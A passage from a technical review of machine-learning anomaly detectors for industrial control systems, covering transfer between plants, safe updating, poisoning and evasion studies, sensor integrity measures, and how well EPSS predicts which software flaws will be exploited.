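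Hakim and colleagues had replaced exact port numbers with four broad groups to stop the models from memorising ports, but the models learned to use the groups as a shortcut. The decision tree's most influential feature was a missing destination port, which occurs in 40.5% of attack traffic in Edge-IIoTset but only 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL-IIoT. WUSTL-IIoT also lacks the connection flags that the models used, which may have lowered their scores further.

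The researchers also tested "balanced" samples of both networks. On these, WUSTL-IIoT appeared easier than Gotham, so they concluded that the choice of sample can reverse which network looks harder. But judging from the scores, attacks made up about 37% of the balanced WUSTL-IIoT sample and only 10% of the Gotham one. F1 rises with the share of attacks, so this difference probably explains most of the reversal.

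Adding labelled data from the new network helped some models but not others. The decision tree did not improve until it had 14,805 labelled Gotham samples, when its F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.64. One neural network reached 0.59 with 2,961 samples but fell to 0.43 with 14,805, and another never improved. Few plants could supply thousands of labelled samples that include attacks.

Cars allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can apply the same attack to two models. Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026), in *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, trained five detectors on normal traffic only and tested them on seven datasets of messages between the control units inside cars. One dataset contains identical attacks on an Opel Astra and a Renault Clio. A detector that looks for broken associations between messages had an F1 of 89% on the Clio and 30% on the Astra, where it was no better than guessing. The difference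 probably comes from the two cars' normal traffic.

The ranking of the detectors changed from dataset to dataset. One detector, which models the order of messages, had an F1 of 99.9% on the dataset from its developers' paper but 23% on the Clio. Koltai and colleagues conclude that a result on one dataset does not reliably predict results on another.

### The claim of moving from SWaT to WADI

*Ti-iLSTM* (Joshi, Zahid and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.957 on WADI for a small LSTM trained on SWaT and applied without retraining. Detectors trained on WADI itself score far lower on it.

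However, Joshi and colleagues ignored the datasets' attack labels and created their own with three rules, so the F1 score measures how well the model reproduces those rules, not how well it detects the recorded attacks. They labelled a sample anomalous if a pump was on but the tank level did not change, if a valve was open but almost no water flowed, or if a sensor reading barely changed when a pump or valve switched state.

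The rules seem to flag much of normal operation as anomalous. They label 162,824 of the 271,916 WADI samples (60%) as anomalies, while real attacks make up about 6% to 7% of WADI's test data. Against the rules' labels, a detector that always raised an alarm would have an F1 of 0.75. The model clearly beats that, so it learned something that carried over to the second dataset. But its ten inputs include the valve, flow and level readings that the rules use, and a plant could run the three rules without a model.

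The paper omits other details, such as which WADI sensor replaces the one measuring the pressure difference across SWaT's filter. The SWaT score may also be too high, because the test seems to have included samples the model had trained on. The reported results cover 29,991 windows, almost exactly the number of samples listed as training data (30,000).

Joshi and colleagues ran their model on an industrial controller with 4 gigabytes of memory, where it used about 709 megabytes. This is useful evidence that the model can run on such hardware, but to show that its attack detection transfers, they would need to test the unchanged model on WADI's recorded attacks and compare its results with those of the three rules.

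### When only the attack changes

Even at one plant, the best detector depends on the attack. Blakely compared the detectors' rankings between pairs of disturbances, using a coefficient that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For two disturbances at the same site, the median was 0.42 on the sodium loop and 0.48 in the simulator. For the same disturbance at both sites, the median was 0.60. These numbers are uncertain because there were only ten detectors, but a new kind of attack may change a ranking more than a new plant does.

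One of Blakely's detectors looks for sudden changes in readings, and it caught four kinds of disturbance on the sodium loop almost perfectly. But when a disturbance shifted readings by a constant amount, its AUC was 0.50, because the differences between consecutive readings stayed the same. When a disturbance froze sensors at extreme values, its AUC fell to about 0.44, because a frozen sensor's readings change less than a healthy one's. PCA separated the frozen sensors perfectly. A plant is therefore safer with two simple detectors that measure different things than with two versions of the same detector.

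In the car study, a one-class SVM reached an F1 of 90% on injected messages with a chosen identifier but only 3% on replayed messages. A good overall score can hide such gaps. GDN's overall AUC on HAI was 0.89, but its AUC for individual attack periods ranged from 0.25 to nearly 1.

### Checking, updating and rolling back

Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole. It combines the findings above with ordinary engineering caution.

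1. Train on older normal data, set the threshold, and run the detector unchanged over the most recent weeks. Count the false alarms for each week separately, because an average can hide a steady rise.
2. Assemble a fixed set of test attacks, staged or simulated. Include a replay, a slow drift, a frozen sensor and an attack that lasts most of the planned update window. Record which ones the detector catches, and add new kinds of attack regularly, since normal data cannot reveal a fall in recall.
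3. Once the detector is live, track D over a window of past data, along with the share of samples above the threshold. The second number catches changes among the highest scores that D misses.
4. If either number rises, find the cause before updating anything. Check maintenance logs, setpoint changes and a manual reading at the equipment. A long attack can raise both numbers too, so staff should treat an unexplained rise as a possible incident.
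5. Make the smallest change that works. Try a new threshold first, then a new mean and covariance, and retrain the model only if both fail.
6. Update only from periods that staff have checked, and use a window much longer than any attack the detector must survive. A ten-hour attack fills 83% of a 12-hour window but only 6% of a week. A longer window adapts more slowly, and it does not stop an attacker who corrupts the training data gradually.
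7. Run the old and new versions side by side on the same live data, and repeat the test attacks on both. Accept the new version only if its false alarms fit the staff's budget and it catches everything the old one caught. If it loses an attack, someone should decide explicitly whether another control covers it.
8. Save each version as a complete set, with its model, sensor list, scaling, mean, covariance, threshold and training dates. Mixing parts from different versions can change the results, as the GDN experiment on HAI showed.
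9. Roll back if the new version exceeds the false-alarm budget, misses a test attack that the old one caught, or turns out to have learned from data recorded during an intrusion. After an intrusion, return to the last version trained before it began and use that version to rescore everything recorded since. If the old version no longer fits the plant, rely on range and timing checks until staff have enough clean data to retrain.

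Operators of a second plant should start again at step 1 with that plant's own data. They can use the first plant's results to help choose which methods to try, but they should not reuse its threshold or detection rates.

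## Testing resistance to tampering

Wear and changed setpoints can make a detector less accurate, and an attacker can do so deliberately. Poisoning corrupts the data a detector learns from, while evasion alters the readings a trained detector receives so that an attack looks normal. A detector's accuracy on clean data is a poor guide to how well it withstands either.

### What the attacker knows and can change

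Researchers have tested detectors against attackers with very different kinds of access:

| Attacker's position | What they know | What they can change | When they act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the plant's data archive | The data format and the general training procedure | Records amounting to at most 10% of the training data | Training |
| In control of some plants in a shared training scheme | The model and the rules for checking data | Those plants' training data | Training |
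| Between a sensor and its controller | How the process behaves | Readings that the controller acts on | Use |
| Between the controllers and the SCADA workstation | Everything about the detector, or only its general type | Some or all of the readings sent to the detector | Use |
| In possession of a classifier's training data | The data and features, but not the model | The features of attack samples | Use |

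*No Need to Know Physics* (2020) explains why the attacker's position matters. False readings sent to a controller can push the process into a dangerous state, while false readings sent onward from the controller can hide an attack already under way.

Attackers have less freedom to fool a detector in an industrial system than in image recognition, as Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) explain in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*. In image recognition, an attacker can often change any pixel of a still picture slightly and take as long as necessary. In an industrial plant, physical laws tie the readings together, so a falsified tank level has to match the flow meters, and if the attacker falsifies those too, they have to match the next stage of the plant. The signals also pass through several controllers, so an attacker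 who has taken over one can change only some of the signals. New readings keep arriving, which leaves little time for calculation, and trying out guesses on the detector could set off an alarm.

The success of a replay attack depends on how many signals the attacker controls. Blakely's detectors missed replayed readings that were consistent with one another. But Erba and colleagues found that replay increased the number of alarms when the attacker controlled less than 95% of the signals, because the old readings no longer matched the rest. This protection disappears if the attacker reaches the historian or the detector's own computer, where all the signals are collected.

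### Eleven detectors and 1% bad data

The most direct evidence on poisoning comes from Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*. They trained 11 detectors on SWaT's normal data after contaminating it in one of three ways:

- Random injection adds randomly chosen attack samples to the normal data.
- Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack samples closest to the average normal sample.
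- Feature noise adds small random errors to some of the normal samples.

The contamination amounted to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training data. The researchers ran every combination three times with different random seeds. This table gives each detector's average F1 after clean training, its largest loss under any contamination, and its training time:

| Detector | What it measures | Clean F1 | Largest loss | Training, seconds |
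|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in rebuilding 30 consecutive samples | 0.881 | 0.442 | 140 |
| Local outlier factor | Local density compared with that of 20 neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 | 37 |
| Angle-based detector | Variation in the angles to 10 neighbours | 0.874 | 0.674 | 250 |
| Autoencoder | Error in rebuilding one sample | 0.867 | 0.302 | 117 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training sample | 0.848 | 0.648 | 264 |
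| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 | 17 |
| PCA | Reconstruction error | 0.813 | 0.045 | 1.5 |
| Histograms | How rare each signal's value is | 0.771 | 0.007 | 4 |
| Cluster-based detector | Distance to clusters of normal data | 0.754 | 0.182 | 7 |
| Isolation forest | Number of random cuts needed to isolate a sample | 0.733 | 0.000 | 5 |
| Robust covariance | Mahalanobis distance from a trimmed centre | 0.726 | 0.126 | 6 |

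The LSTM autoencoder scored highest on clean data, at 0.881, but fell to about 0.440 with 1% random injection. For most of the detectors, 1% is about 2,800 samples, or 46 minutes of readings. The same percentage lowered the scores of local outlier factor to 0.398, nearest neighbours to 0.335 and the angle-based detector to 0.305. At their worst, these three scored between 0.20 and 0.22, about what a detector would get by flagging every sample.

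At low levels, similarity-targeted injection often did less harm than random injection, but at 10% it severely damaged the detectors that rely on neighbours. Random samples cover more kinds of attack, and a sample close to the overall average may still be far from any normal sample. Feature noise had little effect, although the researchers tried only one small noise level.

### Why neighbour methods fail first

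Suppose a nearest-neighbour detector monitors one signal that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in normal operation. It scores each reading by its distance from the five nearest training samples. If an attack produces readings near 5 and the closest normal samples are near 3, the attack scores about 2. Adding five attack samples to the training data reduces that score almost to zero, however many normal samples there are.

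A detector that uses the mean and standard deviation draws on every sample. If 1% of the training data sits at 5, the mean rises to 0.05 and the standard deviation to 1.11. The attack's score falls from 5 to (5 − 0.05)/1.11 ≈ 4.5, so the detector still catches it easily. PCA and histograms also summarise the whole dataset, which probably explains why they held up. More attack samples in the training data can still weaken these detectors. If they made up 9% of it, the score in this example would fall to about 2.6.

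The benchmark covers one plant and includes no contamination optimised to cause damage. The paper cites 2009 research in which deliberate poisoning distorted PCA detectors in particular, so PCA's small loss here doesn't prove it can resist a skilled attacker. Each threshold was also reset using clean, labelled attack data, which few plants have.

The data split may exaggerate the differences between detectors. For every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, the samples were split at random, so the attack samples added to training often came from the same attacks as the test samples. The LSTM autoencoder's test also covered a period from which some of its added samples came. An attacker who poisons a detector to hide a planned attack would want this overlap, but samples left in the archive from an unrelated attack would probably do less harm. The random split also puts normal test samples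 seconds away from training samples, which may account for part of the neighbour methods' lead on clean data.

Choosing PCA over the LSTM autoencoder would lower clean F1 by 0.068 and save most of the training time. A plant can check whether the trade-off is worthwhile by adding 1% of staged or simulated attack samples to a copy of its training data, retraining, and measuring how recall changes on those attacks and on others.

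### Evasion of trained detectors

Several teams have shown that manipulated readings can evade detectors already in use. Erba and colleagues assumed an attacker who could read and alter some of the messages between the controllers and the SCADA system. On WADI, changing 4 of 82 sensors reduced a detector's recall from 0.68 to 0.12. One version of the attack needed no knowledge of the detector's internal settings. The researchers also ran their attacks in real time on an industrial testbed. Physical laws and limited access make evasion harder, but they did not prevent it in this case.

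Zizzo and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2019), also found that an attacker who controls only some of the variables can manipulate detectors built on recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM.

*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems* (Anthi, Williams and colleagues, 2020) tested supervised classifiers on data from a small laboratory power system. The attacker had the training data and features but not the model. Manipulation lowered the F1 score of a random forest by 16 percentage points and that of a single decision tree by 20. The forest then classified 44% of malicious samples as benign. It also flagged 68% of benign samples as malicious, so it was probably a weak detector even before the manipulation.

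*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites recent work in which optimised manipulation still defeated current detectors for industrial data. The paper found only one method with a mathematical guarantee, and that guarantee does not rest on a physical law.

### Protected records

A tamper-evident log attaches cryptographic tags to its entries so that an auditor can later tell whether anyone has changed them, while a tamper-proof log uses special hardware to prevent changes. The joint government information sheet *AI Data Security* recommends digital signatures, secure storage and a record of where training data came from.

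These protections can slow a computer down. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) tested logging on general-purpose computers in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*. One existing tamper-evident system used between 16% and 895% as much processor time as the programs it was logging. Under heavy load, existing systems lost 31% to 98% of their entries, while the researchers' own system lost almost none. The slowdown at a plant is probably smaller, because a historian that stores 51 values a second has a much lighter load than a log of every request to an operating system. However, the researchers did not test a historian.

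The owner must also decide how much data each tag should cover. *Accountability of Things* (2023) notes that tagging every entry scales poorly, while one tag for a whole week cannot show when in that week someone changed the data. With hourly tags, staff could discard one suspect hour and keep the rest. Dedicated security chips add hardware cost and are harder to build in, according to *Embedded Platform Patterns for Distributed and Secure Logging* (2023).

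A valid tag shows only that nobody changed the record after the system tagged it, so a historian protected by tags would still have stored SWaT's false 700 mm level. Tags also don't correct honest mistakes, such as forgetting to label an attack before exporting the data for training.

### Independent sensors

Most sensor messages in industrial systems are neither encrypted nor authenticated, according to *Distort to Detect, not Affect* (2022), so the receiving device can't tell a real sensor from an impostor. A second sensor helps if its readings reach the detector by a separate route, because an intruder in a shared controller can falsify the readings from both sensors.

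The extra sensor can measure a different quantity. *Side-channel based intrusion detection for industrial control systems* (2017) proposes measuring a controller's electromagnetic emissions to check whether its software is behaving normally. This check still works after an intruder takes over the controller because it doesn't rely on the controller's own reports. Microphones can also be added to old plants, but *Discussing the Feasibility of Acoustic Sensors for Side Channel-aided Industrial Intrusion Detection* (2019) warns that interpreting the recordings requires knowledge of the industrial process.

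Other designs check whether a reading comes from the right device. *NoiSense* (2017) uses each sensor's noise as a fingerprint, since small manufacturing differences are hard to imitate. *A PUF-Based Security Framework for Fault and Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds a hardware component that learns the sensors' characteristics and communicates with the existing controller, without changing the system's architecture. *Distort to Detect* adds deliberate distortions to the readings as a check, but these have to be so small that the readings can mask them.

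With any of these methods, the owner pays for equipment, installation and calibration, and staff have another source of false alarms to investigate. Duplicating a sensor does not always help. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor vulnerabilities, notes that redundancy is ineffective against electromagnetic interference conducted into the equipment. A sensor that works on a different physical principle and has its own wiring and power supply is safer than a second copy. For a single critical tank, a separate level gauge that staff read by eye may be enough.

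### Physical consistency checks

Rules such as GeCo's tank equation can expose false readings while a plant is running. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, used similar rules to keep poisoned data out of training. In federated learning, several plants train one detector by sharing changes to the model instead of their data. This protects confidential data, but the coordinator cannot see whether a plant trained on false data.

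The researchers simulated ten plants by dividing up SWaT's normal recording, and gave an attacker control of three. They derived two kinds of rule from clean data. One links a pump or valve to the flow it should produce, and the other links a tank's change in level to the metered flows. Each rule has a tolerance:

ε = 1.5 × the 99.9th percentile of the rule's error on clean data

The coordinator rejects a batch of training data if more than 1% of its rows break a rule. On SWaT, WADI and BATADAL, this check rejected none of 25 untampered batches.

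Without the check, poisoning with replayed attack data lowered recall on the targeted attacks by 11.7 percentage points when the coordinator simply averaged the plants' model changes. In a related test, targeted recall fell by 6.0 to 8.6 points while overall F1 did not fall, so tests for poisoning have to examine recall for each attack separately.

With nine rules, the consistency check prevented an average of 78% of the loss in recall across five ways of combining the plants' changes (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%). The attacker in this test knew the rules and altered the poisoned data to satisfy them. This change alone removed 55% of the damage because it distorted the data. One flow meter ended up reading −62 cubic metres an hour, which a simple range check would catch. The consistency check still excluded an average of only 1.1 of the three malicious plants.

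The protection depends on how well the plant is metered. Five rules covered 12 of 35 SWaT attacks, and nine covered 20. The researchers loosened their criteria to get nine rules after the original five missed SWaT's ten-hour attack, so the nine could cover a smaller share of new attacks. On WADI, where customers' water use is unmetered, the rules covered 3 of 14 attacks. On HAI, the software found only three weak rules, and the coordinator would have accepted every batch.

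The rules take little computing, but the plant has to install and maintain enough meters. Proving to the coordinator that a batch passes, without revealing the data, took 12 seconds and 3.8 gigabytes of memory. The proof covers 32 randomly chosen rows out of 1,024 and doesn't show that the plant trained on the batch it submitted, so a dishonest plant could submit clean data and train on different data.

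Writing rules by hand takes engineers' time. *PIA* (2026) instead uses a language-model agent to design checks from the plant's documentation and normal data, without seeing any attacks. Even good rules can fail, and *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes an attack that evaded a neural detector and a plant's rule checks at the same time.

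### Vetting data before retraining

Software can also search the training data for samples that don't belong. Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, train a simple autoencoder and record how closely it rebuilds each sample during the early rounds of training. The software treats samples whose progress is unlike that of most others as suspect and removes them. The user doesn't need to know how much of the data is contaminated. Across eight models and ten datasets, cleaning improved F1 by an average of 11.2%. *CLEANet* (Zhang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) keeps suspect samples but gives them less weight in training.

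Automatic cleaning can discard rare but normal behaviour. SWaT's start-up period, for example, is only about 3% of the normal recording, and if the software removed it, the detector might raise an alarm at every start-up. Masakuna and colleagues accept this risk by assuming that anomalies in training data are harmful noise. At a plant, it would be safer for the software to list suspect periods for staff to check against maintenance records. These checks take staff time, and the old model stays in use until they are finished.

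Cleaning training data works best when contamination is rare and looks different from normal data. If an intruder has been active for months, the intruder's activity may be common in the recording and look normal. CISA and its partner agencies therefore also ask owners to control who can view, access or modify the data used for training.

### Varied detectors

*Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) combines an LSTM, an autoencoder and an isolation forest, on the argument that fooling three different methods is much harder than fooling one. The poisoning benchmark supports part of this argument, since 1% contamination halved the LSTM autoencoder's F1 but did not reduce the isolation forest's.

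Different types of model can share the same weaknesses. Erba and colleagues found that readings manipulated without knowledge of the detector worked against autoencoders, LSTMs and convolutional networks. All three learn from the same sensor readings, so a falsified reading reaches all of them. A PCA model, a physical rule and a network detector that uses separate data make a more varied set of detectors.

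The main expense of running three detectors is staff time, with computing power a small part. Staff have to maintain a threshold and an update history for each detector and investigate false alarms from all three. If an alarm requires two of the three detectors to agree, an attacker can prevent it by fooling any two.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers add correctly labelled, manipulated attack samples to the training data so that the model learns to recognise them. Anthi and colleagues added a fifth of their most damaging samples and report that F1 rose by 2 percentage points for the random forest and 11 for the decision tree. They tested on other samples made by the same method and caution that nobody can anticipate every kind of manipulation.

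Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* that a model trained this way was 95% accurate on real SWaT attack data it had not seen in training. This figure is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right on 88% of the samples in SWaT's attack recording.

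Hu, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Strong CPS Defender*, train a detector in repeated rounds. In each round, an automated attacker searches for new ways to push the system into an unsafe state, and the detector then learns from the samples it misclassified. The final detector caught 89 of 103 test attacks on the simulated Tennessee Eastman process, with a third of the false-positive rate of the best competing detector. On a real robotic arm it caught 38 of 44 attacks, but with so few attacks, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 73% to 94%.

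Training and testing the detector took 336 attacks on the simulator and 300 on the robotic arm, so the method depends on a testbed or an accurate simulator. The detector also learns the attacks that the automated attacker finds, and a different attacker may find others. Developers can measure that risk by applying the withholding test to each kind of manipulation.

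## Predicting which software flaws will be exploited

To decide which software flaws to fix first, a plant needs a forecast of which ones attackers will use. Detectors don't provide this forecast. Each publicly disclosed flaw gets an identifier on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, and there are too many to fix them all. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the list grew by 25,068 flaws in 2022, and cites research in which the median company fixed only 15.5% of its open flaws in a month. Empirical Security, a company founded by some of the same researchers, reports that disclosures more than tripled in 2026, while the number of exploited flaws did not keep pace.

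Many organisations decide which software flaws to fix first using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 but not how likely anyone is to exploit it. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, publishes EPSS scores for free.

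### How EPSS produces a score

The training labels come from security companies' sensors, which include intrusion-detection systems and decoy machines. For each flaw and each day, the label is 1 if any sensor recorded an attempt to exploit that flaw that day, and 0 otherwise. An attempt counts even if it fails, or if the targeted machine doesn't have the flaw. For version 3, Jacobs and colleagues collected 6.4 million such records from mid-2016 to the end of 2022, covering 12,243 flaws, or 6.4% of all those published. Other definitions of exploitation give lower shares. Several of the estimates that Jericho (2024) collected in *known exploited vulnerabilities kev thoughts part two* are below 1%.

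Version 3 used 1,477 inputs for each flaw. Most identified the vendor, the type of weakness, and keywords in the description. Others recorded the flaw's age, its CVSS components, mentions on Twitter, and whether anyone had published code that exploits it. One recorded whether the flaw was in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

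The model consists of gradient-boosted decision trees. The software builds the trees in sequence, instead of independently as in a random forest, and fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left. If F is the running total for a flaw with inputs x, h is the new tree's output and η is a small step size, then

F_m(x) = F_(m−1)(x) + η × h_m(x)

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−F(x)))

The second line turns the final total into a probability. Version 3 used 65 rounds with a step size of 0.11. As an invented example, suppose the average flaw has a 4% chance of exploitation, so F starts at −3.18. If the trees add 1.5 because exploit code is public and 0.8 because an attacker can use the flaw remotely, F rises to −0.88 and the score to 29%. Without public exploit code, the score would be 8.5%.

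The scores change daily because their inputs change. Parla (2024), in *Efficacy of EPSS in High Severity CVEs found in CISA KEV*, reports that the EPSS version 2 score for Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library, fell by more than 30 percentage points when a module for it disappeared from Metasploit, a popular attack-testing toolkit. The score recovered about 25 days later, when the module returned.

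The model does not use recent attacks as an input. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives two reasons. The sensor data on attacks has commercial value, and scores that tracked this data would reveal it. Also, when the developers tried including recent attacks, the model gave low scores to every flaw with no recorded attacks, even though the sensors might have missed them. FIRST therefore advises users to let direct evidence of exploitation override the score.

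### Coverage, efficiency and effort

The developers renamed recall and precision for people who manage patches:

coverage = exploited flaws that were prioritised / all exploited flaws

efficiency = exploited flaws that were prioritised / all prioritised flaws

They also measure effort, the share of all published flaws that a strategy prioritises. A flaw counts as exploited here if the sensors recorded an attempt to exploit it in the 30 days after it was scored.

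The current version, version 5, came out on 15 June 2026 and scores more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a ranking score of 0.633, against 0.514 for version 4 on the same data, where random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. The announcement gives no coverage or efficiency. The latest such figures are for version 4, from Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, and the table puts them below the results for version 3:

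| Test | Strategy | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3 | CVSS of 9.1 or higher | 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| Version 3 | EPSS, similar effort | 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| Version 3 | EPSS of 0.36 or higher | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
| Version 3 | Everything in the KEV catalog | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |
| Version 4 | CVSS of 7 or higher | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| Version 4 | EPSS, similar coverage | 6% | about 75% | 47% |

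The version 4 test included about 239,000 flaws. The CVSS strategy required fixing about 121,000 of them, while the EPSS strategy achieved roughly the same coverage by fixing about 14,000.

The developers avoided one common error in the version 3 test by training on data up to October 2022 and testing on data from December. But the 0.36 threshold seems to be the one that gave the best F1 in the test month itself, so that row is probably a best case. The training and test labels also came from the same network of sensors, so the results measure how well EPSS forecasts what those sensors will record, which may differ from what attackers do elsewhere. CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, objected in 2022 that "probability of exploitation in the wild" was a misleading name for the output.

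Version 3 was also well calibrated. In a plot of its predicted probabilities against observed frequencies, the results lay close to the ideal line. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if exploited, 0 if not), was 0.0162. Jacobs and colleagues call this very low, but even an uninformative forecast of rare events can get a low Brier score. Giving every flaw the average probability of about 4% would have scored 0.039, and Version 3's score was nearly 60% lower than that.

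### From 30 days to a year

Plants often plan maintenance by the year. If a flaw's 30-day probability p stayed the same and each period were independent of the others, the probability over a year would be

P(year) = 1 − (1 − p)^(365/30)

For p = 0.5%, this gives 1 − 0.995^12.17 ≈ 5.9%. A 30-day probability of 1% becomes 11.5%, and one of 10% becomes 72%. The 0.5% case is realistic, since the database Vulners listed a score of 0.501% and a CVSS score of 8.3 for an advisory on ABB's AC500 V3 controllers in February 2026.

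Neither assumption is safe. Suppose 1,000 flaws each have a correct score of 0.5%, so attackers exploit five of them in an average month. Over a year, they exploit 0.5% of the flaws if they use the same five every month, and about 6% if they use five new ones each month. The formula gives a number near the top of that range. Real exploitation falls somewhere between. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* describes activity against individual flaws that stops and starts.

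The score can also jump, for instance when someone publishes exploit code or the developers change the model. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213* shows one flaw's score rising from 0.04% to 0.71% on the day version 5 came out. The formula would turn that into a rise from 0.5% to 8.3% a year, though attackers' behavior probably hadn't changed.

The result is the probability that sensors anywhere in the world will record an attempt to exploit the flaw, not the probability of an attack on a particular plant. According to the Cyentia study, half of all exploited flaws never show up in more than one in 5,000 organisations (0.02%).

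### Why independent tests look worse

Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, looked up the EPSS scores of all 1,226 flaws then in the KEV catalog at the start of every month before CISA listed them. Only 244 (19.9%) had ever reached 0.5, and 102 (8.3%) had reached 0.9. Another 275 (22.4%) had no score before they were listed. Of the flaws that did have scores, about a quarter had reached 0.5.

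Parla had found much the same for version 3. Of 57 recent flaws with a CVSS score of at least 9 that entered the catalog between March 2023 and July 2024, 42 had consistently low exploit-prediction scores beforehand. More than two thirds of all 250 flaws added in that period scored below 0.36 just before listing, whereas in the developers' own test 67.8% of exploited flaws had scored at or above that threshold.

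Much of the contradiction probably arises because the tests count different things. The sensors recorded attempts on almost 8,000 flaws in December 2022, out of 12,243 in the previous six and a half years. Most of the 8,000 must have been old flaws that attackers were still targeting, and a model can learn to recognize such flaws. The KEV tests cover flaws around the time that CISA first confirms that they have been exploited, which is a harder problem and closer to what people expect from a prediction. All but two of the flaws from 2022 or earlier in Parla's study had high scores before CISA listed them, which fits this explanation.

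KEV listing dates are an imperfect test, however, for several reasons:

- CISA may list a flaw long after attackers start using it. One flaw in Parla's sample, in the data-processing software Apache Flink, joined the catalog in May 2024, although a security company had seen extensive exploitation in the winter of 2020–21. Its high score before listing was hardly a forecast.
- CISA lists a flaw only once there is a patch or other remedy, so the date depends partly on the vendor.
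- Some flaws are exploited before they have a CVE identifier, and EPSS cannot score those. This is a real gap in protection, but it says little about the model.
- The catalog covers few of the flaws that the sensors see. It can be used to estimate how many important flaws EPSS misses, but not how many of its warnings are wrong.

Koscinski and colleagues used monthly snapshots, so they could also have missed a rise in the last weeks before listing. Their data spans three versions of the model, all of which have since been replaced.

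*EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late*, a later test by the security vendor Nucleus Security, followed 22 flaws added to CISA's KEV catalog between October 2025 and March 2026. Every score rose two days after listing, but KEV membership was an input to EPSS in version 3, at least, so the listing itself would account for part of the rise. The more useful finding is that attackers were already exploiting eight of the 22 flaws before CISA listed them.

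The developers have answered this kind of criticism in general terms. Cyentia Institute's *Why does EPSS score some CVEs on the KEV so low?* points out that people seem to compile the KEV catalog by hand, at one point in time, while EPSS learns from ongoing activity. KEV flaws with low scores more often require local access or existing privileges, or have no published exploit code. Empirical Security's *Probability and Prediction* adds that one missed flaw cannot refute a probability, and that critics should compare all forecasts with all outcomes.

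That second argument is correct but incomplete. If 200,000 flaws each have a true probability of 0.5%, attackers will exploit about 1,000 of them in the next 30 days, and a perfect forecaster would have given all of them a low score. But 1,226 flaws are too many to dismiss as an anecdote, and good calibration doesn't help a plant that left one of the 1,000 unpatched. SCADA StrangeLove (2025), a blog on industrial security, estimates that a threshold of 10% misses half of the catalog, and concludes that EPSS is useful for sorting flaws but not for deciding which ones don't matter.

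CVSS is not a better alternative to EPSS. Among 600 Microsoft flaws that Koscinski and colleagues examined, 13 were in the KEV catalog. CVSS gave 12 of them at least 7 out of 10, while EPSS gave nine a score below 0.1 and had no score for three. But CVSS rated most flaws highly, with more than half of the 600 in its top three score bands. An EPSS developer's analysis in Risk Based Prioritization's *EPSS and CISA KEV* found that someone working through all published flaws from the highest score down would reach the KEV ones sooner with EPSS than with CVSS.

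### Why industrial flaws get low scores

Besides the ABB controller advisory, three industrial advisories in the Vulners listings from December 2025 and February 2026 had EPSS scores between 0.3% and 0.5%. One of them had a CVSS score of 8.8. Four advisories are too few to establish a typical EPSS score, but there are good reasons to expect low ones.

Attackers may in fact exploit industrial flaws less often, because the equipment is specialised and much of it is not directly reachable from the internet. But the sensors would also miss many of the attacks that do happen. Jacobs and colleagues say that their partners' devices typically sit at the internet-facing edge of a network and are less suited to detecting attacks on industrial systems. The devices also mainly recognise attacks for which someone has written a signature.

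When sensors miss attacks, models trained on their data underestimate the probability of exploitation. Suppose attackers exploit 1% of a controller vendor's flaws each month, but the sensors record only one in ten of those cases. The rate in the training data is then 0.1%, so the model learns to associate the vendor's name with a low probability. Its scores would look perfectly calibrated against the sensor data but be ten times too low. Users can't tell from a low score alone how much of it is due to missing data.

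EPSS also covers only flaws with a CVE record. Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 identifiers that appeared in public without one on 5 October 2026. An intruder who reaches an exposed controller may not need to exploit a flaw at all, as the snap7 scripts for Siemens controllers show.

A version of EPSS for industrial equipment would need labels from inside plants, but few plants monitor their networks. No one seems to have published test results for such a model.

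### Twenty-nine out of 2,203

EmberOT, which sells monitoring software for industrial networks, reports that only 29 of 2,203 industrial flaws rated high or critical in 2024 and 2025, or 1.32%, are in the KEV catalog. Its press release, *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap ...* (Weekly Voice, 2026), also says that the other 98.4% "have never been confirmed as weaponized", but the remainder is 98.7%.

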